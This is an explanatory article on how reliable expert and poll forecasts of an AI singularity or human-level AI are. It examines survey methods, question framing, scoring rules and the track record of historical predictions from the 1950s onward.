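# How Reliable Are Expert Forecasts of an AI Singularity, and What Do Anonymous Polls About It Show?

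## What a singularity forecast claims, and what would make it reliable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast, or so strange, that people can no longer foresee what follows. Individual writers have predicted dates for it since the 1960s. More recently, dates have also come from surveys, in which researchers ask experts for probabilities and years, and from online polls open to anyone. Either way, the public mostly hears a single year. How reliable that year is depends on which event the respondents had in mind, whether they thought it would happen at all, and who they were.

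### Three events under one name

The oldest version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good meant a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this repeated improvement an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

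Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good's argument but thought it stopped short of the most disturbing part. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a limit on foresight, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". AI was only one of his routes to it, alongside computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because another writer had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline in "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats the claim.

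The most famous date for the singularity is 2045, from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil described a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and in which people merge with their machines. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that also runs large surveys of AI researchers, reconstructs his calculation. Kurzweil extrapolated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That spending would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity each year, which matches his estimate for all living human brains combined. Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations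 per second and each year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts saw no reason for the event to wait for a factor of a billion. If Kurzweil had required only equality, the same curve would have given a date more than ten years earlier. In the same book, he gave a separate date, 2029, for a computer passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The two milestones are sixteen years apart, and the publisher's description of his later book keeps roughly the same gap.

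These accounts also disagree about what anyone can predict. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI theory, sorted them into three schools and observed that their strong claims contradict one another. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict arrival dates fairly precisely. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, and Good's that progress leaves the old curve as soon as machines take over the research. The conflict matters less for the date of the first smarter-than-human machine, because Vinge thought prediction would fail only after that machine existed and was willing to date its arrival. It matters a good deal for Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he reached by extending a hardware curve about sixteen years past his own date for machines that match people.

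In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished AI at least as intelligent as an average human from "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that each step would follow "soon after" the last, which he defined as within decades. He considered this conservative and noted that some would say days for the last step. Two people could therefore agree on the year of human-level AI and still differ by decades on when superintelligence will arrive.

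An intelligence explosion may happen in stages. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. The software explosion would probably come first, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They broadly agreed that AI agents would move from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

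### What surveys ask about instead

Nobody has a test for the moment when foresight fails, so survey researchers usually ask about a substitute, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work. The threshold varies between surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used a looser definition when it compared individual forecasters, requiring only that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledged that even this definition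 did not fit some of those forecasters well.

AI Impacts uses a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its surveys also ask about the full automation of labour, when every occupation could be fully automated. These sound like near neighbours. Yet in AI Impacts' 2023 survey the median date for the second was 69 years later than for the first, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. (Language models drafted most of that text, a RAND report, and human researchers checked it.)

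None of these substitutes has to come before a singularity or lead to one. AGI might arrive without an intelligence explosion following, if experiments or chip factories hold research back. The explosion might also start before AGI, since a system could automate AI research without being good at law or accountancy. A forecast of AGI is therefore evidence about a singularity only when combined with a view of how the two are connected, and most surveys don't provide one.

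### When, and whether

Forecasters use the word "forecast" to mean the probability that an event will happen by a given date, such as a 30% chance by 2040. Someone who does this for every year gives a probability distribution, which can be drawn as a curve that rises over time and levels off at the probability they assign to the event ever happening. The median year is the year the curve reaches 50%. If the curve levels off at 40%, the person has no median year, even if they have definite views about when the event would happen if it did.

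Discussions of when a singularity will happen can easily overlook whether it will happen. Vinge, whose dates people still quote, began one section by granting that "maybe it won't happen at all". Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. That places his median between 2040 and 2100, and he did not narrow it further there.

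The Forecasting Research Institute kept the two questions apart in the spring of 2026, when it surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people chosen for a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. It first asked for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Then it asked for the timing, supposing that this happens, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The year that travels is 2050. But 2050 is a median on condition that the event happens this century, and to drop the condition one has to multiply:

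| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Chance by then, with no condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

If we draw a straight line between the last two rows, the unconditional curve crosses 50% around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the conditional median of 2050. This is only an illustration, because the figures are medians of separate answers and may not all match any one panelist's views. If the chance of the event were 40% instead of 80%, the conditional median would still be 2050, but there would be no unconditional median because the probability would never reach 50%.

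A group's "median year" can mean either the middle of the respondents' own median years or the year when a single curve combining their forecasts reaches 50%. In the first method, "never" should count as later than any year. If five respondents answer 2035, 2045, 2060, never and never, the median is 2060. Excluding the two who said never would change it to 2045.

### Keeping score

Someone has to define what counts as the event before anyone can judge whether a forecast was right. Forecasters call this definition the resolution criteria. Kurzweil accepted something similar when he bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Vinge offered no test for greater-than-human intelligence, so people may argue about whether he was right even after 2030.

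Under an unusual rule, the panel itself decides the outcome of the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question by majority. This makes clear who the judge is, but it also makes the forecast a prediction of what the panelists will one day think, which readers can misunderstand. An earlier question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. An answer of 30% for one scenario means that three in ten panelists would pick it, not that the scenario has a 30% chance of coming true. Comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post launching the panel, show that the institute revised its report after a reader explained an error of this sort.

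With a rule in place, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which makes that a useful baseline to beat.

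Because the score squares each error, forecasters who overstate their confidence can expect a worse score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 90% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

Calibration is a narrower idea that measures how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. About seven in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. If 30% of the questions in a tournament resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, even though their answers don't help anyone tell which questions will resolve "yes".

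A forecast of a singularity by 2045 cannot be scored for another nineteen years unless the event comes early. Even then, a single outcome cannot show whether events the forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The years before 2045 provide a little evidence about which forecasters are more accurate, but the amount depends heavily on what happens. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and another gives it 2%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the evidence favors the second forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 98% chance and the first gave it 75%. If AGI has arrived, the evidence favors the first forecaster by 12.5 to 1.

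Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, we can only judge reliability indirectly, by looking at how the same people did on AI questions that came due sooner, how older predictions turned out, or how well experts have forecast other technologies. We can also check whether answers stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. According to Sarma and colleagues, wording can shift the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is held constant. All of these checks require extrapolating from other questions to a singularity forecast that nobody can score.

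### Who gets asked

Because a singularity forecast has no accuracy score, people judge it by the standing of the forecasters. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses", none of whose forecasts seems especially reliable. Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have money to raise. AI researchers at large have less commercial interest, but being able to design an algorithm doesn't make them good at judging where a whole field is going. Superforecasters have a track record, but mostly over short ranges, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its panel, explains that much of that record concerns geopolitics. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have a good collective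 record on near-term events, but 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. Other forecasts come from the general public and from people who answer polls on websites.

How respondents were selected matters as much as which group they belong to. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being asked. A researcher who draws 500 names at random from a register of 10,000 can calculate how far the result might be off by chance, although non-response still makes it less reliable. In an opt-in poll, the respondents are whoever found the poll and chose to answer, so their chances of being included are unknown. Either kind of poll can be anonymous, because organisers can withhold names or never collect them.

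Expert panels are often closer to opt-in polls than the word "expert" suggests. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers recruited 272 participants through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. They could track only the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The other 109 participants presumably came through the last two routes, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and did not take part.

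Self-selected groups can give very different answers from wider ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains part of the difference, but the organisers also changed the wording and answer format, and AI progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

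## How an expert survey arrives at a year

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and claims that experts expect human-level AI by a certain year are often based on its results. That year comes from a calculation with several steps and may not match any respondent's own answer. Some of the choices made in the calculation shift the year by decades.

### Who receives the invitation

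AI Impacts defines an expert as someone who has recently published at a leading AI venue. Its first two surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about AI risk would have less influence on who took part. AI Impacts also sends reminders and pays participants. Grace mentions sending $50 each to about 2,000 people.

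Most researchers who are invited don't answer. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 participants, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that this wave drew 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, about 10%, and that the researchers analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake. Such rates are ordinary for a survey this large. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

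A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page, so Grace can largely rule out the possibility that many left because they disliked what they saw. She also compared respondents with non-respondents on the details she could look up. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the published date slightly earlier.

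Most of her other checks address a different worry, that frightened researchers might inflate the survey's estimates of extinction risk. They are fairly convincing on that point but provide little evidence about dates, and nobody knows which years the other 85% or 90% would have given.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks each timing question in one of two forms. Half of the respondents get three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the event to reach each one. The other half get three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Each person sees the same form throughout the survey, and either form gives three points on a curve of how likely that person thinks the event is over time.

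To fill in the rest of the curve, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. The simplest member of the family is easy to write down. If *m* is the number of years until the person's 50% point, then

chance within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Answers of 3 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90% fall almost exactly on this curve with *m* = 20. Other sets of answers need a curve with a different shape. Because there are three answers and only two numbers to adjust, the curve often passes near the answers instead of through them.

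Every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, so using one assumes that the event will happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe. A respondent might give chances of 5%, 10% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and think the probability will never go above 30%. That person has no median year, but the gamma curve closest to their answers reaches 50% after about 150 years, and the calculation uses that curve.

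The researchers then average the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. Headlines report the year in which this mean reaches 50%, which can differ from the average of the respondents' median years. Suppose an optimist has a median of 10 years and a sceptic has a median of 100, and both their curves have the simple shape above. The average of their medians is 55 years. But after 26 years the optimist's curve has reached about 84% and the sceptic's about 16%, so the mean is 50% and the published date would be 26 years away.

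The 2016 answers on full automation of labour show how much the forecast year can depend on the way answers are summarised. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that wave, gives a median of 100 years for a 50% chance, or 2116. The averaged curve for the same wave gives 2136. Part of the difference may arise because the table of medians seems to leave out respondents who were given fixed dates and cover only those given fixed probabilities.

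People who receive fixed dates consistently give later forecasts than people who receive fixed probabilities, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 waves. In 2023, the combined curve for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-dates group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. AI Impacts had assigned the two forms at random, so the difference must come from the form of the question and not from who answered it. A list running to 50 years ahead may make distant dates seem normal, but nobody has established the cause.

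In the preprint of that paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which form was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The combined curve reached 50% after 24 years. The well-known forecast of 2047 is thus a compromise between 2040 and 2057.

### What the four waves found

| Wave | People in the survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
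|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave 2059 for the 2022 wave, before small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date by a year. Not everyone in a wave answers every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation.

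The forecast arrival of HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. The passage of time accounts for only eight years of that 27-year drop. The rest came from researchers changing their forecasts, mostly between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its list of venues during that period, but authors from the new venues held views similar to those from the old ones, so the wider list probably doesn't explain the change.

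Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 estimated dates for the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, and on average these dates moved only one year earlier, though eleven moved later. The comparison is a little unfair, because people already expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left no room for a 13-year drop. Still, respondents seem to base their date for machines doing everything more on a general impression of the field than on a tally of particular skills. That impression may be right, but the forecast moved 13 years after fourteen months of news, and there is little reason to think the next fourteen months won't move it again.

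The published graphs also show a 95% confidence interval, which is easy to misunderstand. It describes how far the average might have shifted if AI Impacts had drawn different respondents from the same pool. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents were no closer to agreement.

### Two questions, 56 years apart

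If unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation better too, so full automation of labour ought to arrive with HLMI or shortly afterwards. In the 2024 wave, the forecast date for full automation is 56 years later. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the dates must be wrong by 28 years or more. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because it would only make each estimate more precise.

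Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists, though they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expect wars or bans might give later dates for full automation. This could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, fear of disruption would have to reduce the probability by two thirds. HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while the simple curve with a median of 93 years, the 2023 figure for full automation, gives only about a 16% chance by then.

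The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to be automated. The category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. Respondents may also think of physical labour when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may imagine employers replacing their workers, although the instructions are to consider only whether machines could do the work.

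AI Impacts also estimates a date in a third way. It asks respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI has covered since they started working in it, then extrapolates at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This gives the HLMI estimate only limited support, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

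The headlines nearly always use HLMI. When AI Impacts announced the 2022 results, it described its own combined forecast as biased because it left out the answers on full automation. The simple curve gives a rough estimate of the 2023 result if both questions counted equally. With medians of 24 and 93 years, it comes close to the published dates for a 10% chance, which are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, so it is a decent approximation of the real curves. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 44 years, in 2067, so the same survey could have produced a headline date twenty years later.

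Comparing survey waves is somewhat safer than relying on any single date, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. Since 2022, the date for HLMI has moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation 66 years earlier. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI barely changed, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asks about the link between human-level machines and a singularity, which most surveys skip. Respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent rated the chance that this argument is broadly correct as "about even" (41–60%). A median like that can hide a lot of disagreement. In 2016, 29% of respondents considered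 the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 50% considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

In 2023 the median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty years. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would mean a 10% chance by 2049 and a 60% chance by 2077, so reading 2047 as the experts' date for a singularity leaves out the delay they expect.

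### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions every month to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others, alongside members of the public. AI Impacts, by contrast, sends out a new mailing for each wave. The conditional median of 2050 for AGI comes from LEAP's eighth wave, in the spring of 2026.

Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100 moves the 50% point to the 62.5th percentile of that forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625), or roughly 2057. This is only approximate, because the calculation multiplies one median by another. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and the three answers for 2050, supposing it arrives, are 80%, 50% and 20%. Multiplying the medians gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The true median depends on who gave which answer:

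| Answers for 2050 from the panelists at 95%, 80% and 40% | Each panelist's overall chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 20% | 76%, 40%, 8% | 40% |
| 50%, 80%, 20% | 47.5%, 64%, 8% | 47.5% |
| 80%, 20%, 50% | 76%, 16%, 20% | 20% |

Multiplying each panelist's own two answers before taking the median would remove the problem.

LEAP's date of 2050 also looks odd next to AI Impacts' 2042, because AGI as LEAP defines it is in most respects an easier target than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, and the machine may cost up to five times as much as a person. The LEAP panelists also answered sixteen months later, after a period of rapid progress. LEAP does require a product that is on sale, and a majority of panelists must agree that AGI exists, which could take a while. The panels also contain different people. Whatever the explanation, the difference is another reason not to treat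 either year as accurate to the nearest decade.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported the answers to LEAP's earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cancer cures on its own. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario.

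A reader objected that the experts had not said this. One panelist might be certain that 23 out of every 100 colleagues will choose the rapid scenario. She would answer 23%, even though she is sure that most of the panel will reject it. Another might see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. He would also answer 23%, but only his answer means what the institute reported. The answers can be read as probabilities if the whole panel will agree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but there is little reason to expect that of a panel that disagrees so much today. Sarma and colleagues note that when LEAP asked about the chance that AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, a quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

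Critics also complained that the panelists could not choose "none of these". If AI outcompeted every software engineer by 2030 but cured no diseases, none of the three descriptions would fit, and panelists would have to guess which one their colleagues would find least wrong. A future in which AI achieved less than the slow scenario describes would also count as slow. The institute defined its question as a choice of the best match, so this isn't an arithmetic error, but it means that 23% doesn't estimate how likely the events in the rapid description are. The institute corrected its report, but the correction could not recover those probabilities because the panelists had never given them.

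### Whose answers count

All of these calculations start from a list of people, and the choice of list can matter as much as how the answers are processed. In an early survey from 2012 and 2013, for example, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. The response rate was about 65% among attendees of the general-intelligence conferences, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers.

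Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance of this was 2040 across all respondents. It was also 2040 among people from the general-intelligence conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had presumably chosen those conferences because they took the prospect seriously. The median was 2050 among both the most-cited authors and the Greek researchers. The overall median might have been different, even if no one's forecast had changed, if the four groups had replied at equal rates or if Müller and Bostrom had invited more of one group and fewer of another.

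AI Impacts takes everyone who published at a fixed set of venues, which avoids choosing experts by hand. But according to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 wave think this method probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

Researchers at universities and at the leading laboratories also seem to hold different views. Among those Field and colleagues interviewed, the university researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth. The median LEAP expert likewise expects much less progress than the heads of those laboratories do. A sample with more laboratory staff would probably produce an earlier date, but it isn't obvious that the date would be more accurate.

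Laboratory researchers, like the people who run their companies, see new systems early and have a commercial interest in them. They also work with people who have bet their careers on rapid progress. Some acknowledge this. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade recruited through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety teams were over-represented, so these interviews can't replace a survey of the laboratories either.

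Conference authors have less money at stake than laboratory staff, but they are not neutral either. People who doubt that a field will progress tend not to enter it, and Sarma and colleagues list the resulting optimism among the possible biases of expert surveys. Many conference authors also work on problems that give them no special view of the most advanced systems. For a forecast of the next year or two, the inside knowledge of laboratory staff is probably worth the risk of bias. Over twenty or thirty years it should count for less, because much will depend on chip supply, energy, investment and regulation, which neither group studies professionally. Grace is similarly cautious about the researchers she surveys, and would treat their forecasts as rough estimates and a reason for more careful analysis, not as numbers to act on.

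## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the 2010s

People have been publishing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of varying quality by 2018. It also mentions 19 surveys, the first from 1972. The predictions people still quote are mostly the embarrassing ones, which give a misleading picture of what the field believed.

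### Simon, Newell and Minsky

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh what he and his colleague Allen Newell expected of computers. They published the speech as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page on an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions, quotes the speech's best-known claim: "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

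The deadline for chess was therefore November 1967. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. That was almost forty years after the speech, about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted.

In a passage of their speech that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". People sometimes remember the speech as predicting human-level AI within ten years, but it gave no date for that, so nobody can score the prediction. Simon supplied a date in a 1965 book on automation, where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a prediction that failed in 1985.

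Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is at most thirty years, that prediction had failed by 1997. In a 1970 *Life* article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the textbook is better evidence of what he believed.

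John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was much less specific. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a computer scientist who remembered him saying that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. That range was almost certain to include the right answer, but it was too wide to plan around.

### The 1972 poll

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, thought there was no objective basis for predicting progress in the field and that researchers could only record opinions. His *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. One question was how many years it would take for a computing system to show adult human-level intelligence.

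AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the answers divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 respondents and put the median at 50 years, or 2022. The poll seems to have offered only about five answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so anyone who thought 35 had to round up or down. Even a true median of 35 years would have been about the same as the 30 to 40 years that Grace found in most later surveys, and longer than the 18 years that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2024.

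The 20-year predictions proved wrong in 1992 and the 50-year predictions in 2022. If the poll is representative, about a third of specialists in 1972 correctly answered "more than 50 years", and hardly any expected human-level AI within a decade or so.

Many of these cautious respondents still took the idea seriously. When asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) surveyed AI experts on when particular products would reach the prototype stage and the market. It was similarly cautious about the field's progress, describing machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

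Published predictions from those years were much bolder. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of public statements, contains six from before 1980. All six expected AI in less than 30 years, which is the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This assumes the six people reached their views independently, which is doubtful in such a small field. The poll had about ten times as many respondents, so it is the better guide to what researchers thought.

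### Why volunteered predictions come early

Whether people publish a prediction about human-level AI depends partly on the date they predict. A researcher who expects it in fifteen years has something exciting to announce, while one who expects it in a hundred years may never mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people are more inclined to state a belief when they think others don't share it.

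It is quite plausible that researchers who expect AI soon are much more willing to publish a prediction than those who expect it later, which would make early dates overrepresented in print. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers expect AI within twenty years and 80 expect it later. If half of the first group publish a date but only one in twenty of the second group do, there will be ten early predictions and four late ones. About 71% of the published predictions will then be early, although only 20% of the researchers hold that view.

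AI Impacts tried to measure the effect by comparing seven surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. The survey date was later in about half of the comparisons and roughly the same in the rest. For example, the median date was 2062 among AI researchers interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel and 2051 in public statements by AI researchers. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade and called the comparison rough. The true gap may be larger, because someone who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 might think it more likely than not by 2040, but the dataset would record 2060.

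Even a survey of every AI researcher would miss people who stayed out of the field because of their doubts. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guessed that the choice of whom to ask could shift the median predicted date by around two decades, while whether the predictions came from statements or surveys would make a difference of less than one decade.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

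The most influential study of old AI predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), seemed to show that expertise made no difference. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned two researchers to search the literature for the study, and they collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

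Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the year a forecaster had given a 50% chance, if there was one, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For surveys, he used the median expert's answer. If a forecaster gave a date only for a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. These rules required a lot of judgement. AI Impacts later pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but anyone who treats the second as a range will record it as 50 years.

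The rules also made the past look more optimistic than it was. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, Armstrong explained that many early writers had declared AI impossible. They gave no date, so they disappeared from the graphs. The 1972 poll stayed in, but it counted as a single prediction, the same as one journalist's guess. (Grace noticed that the dataset appeared to contain it twice, under different names.)

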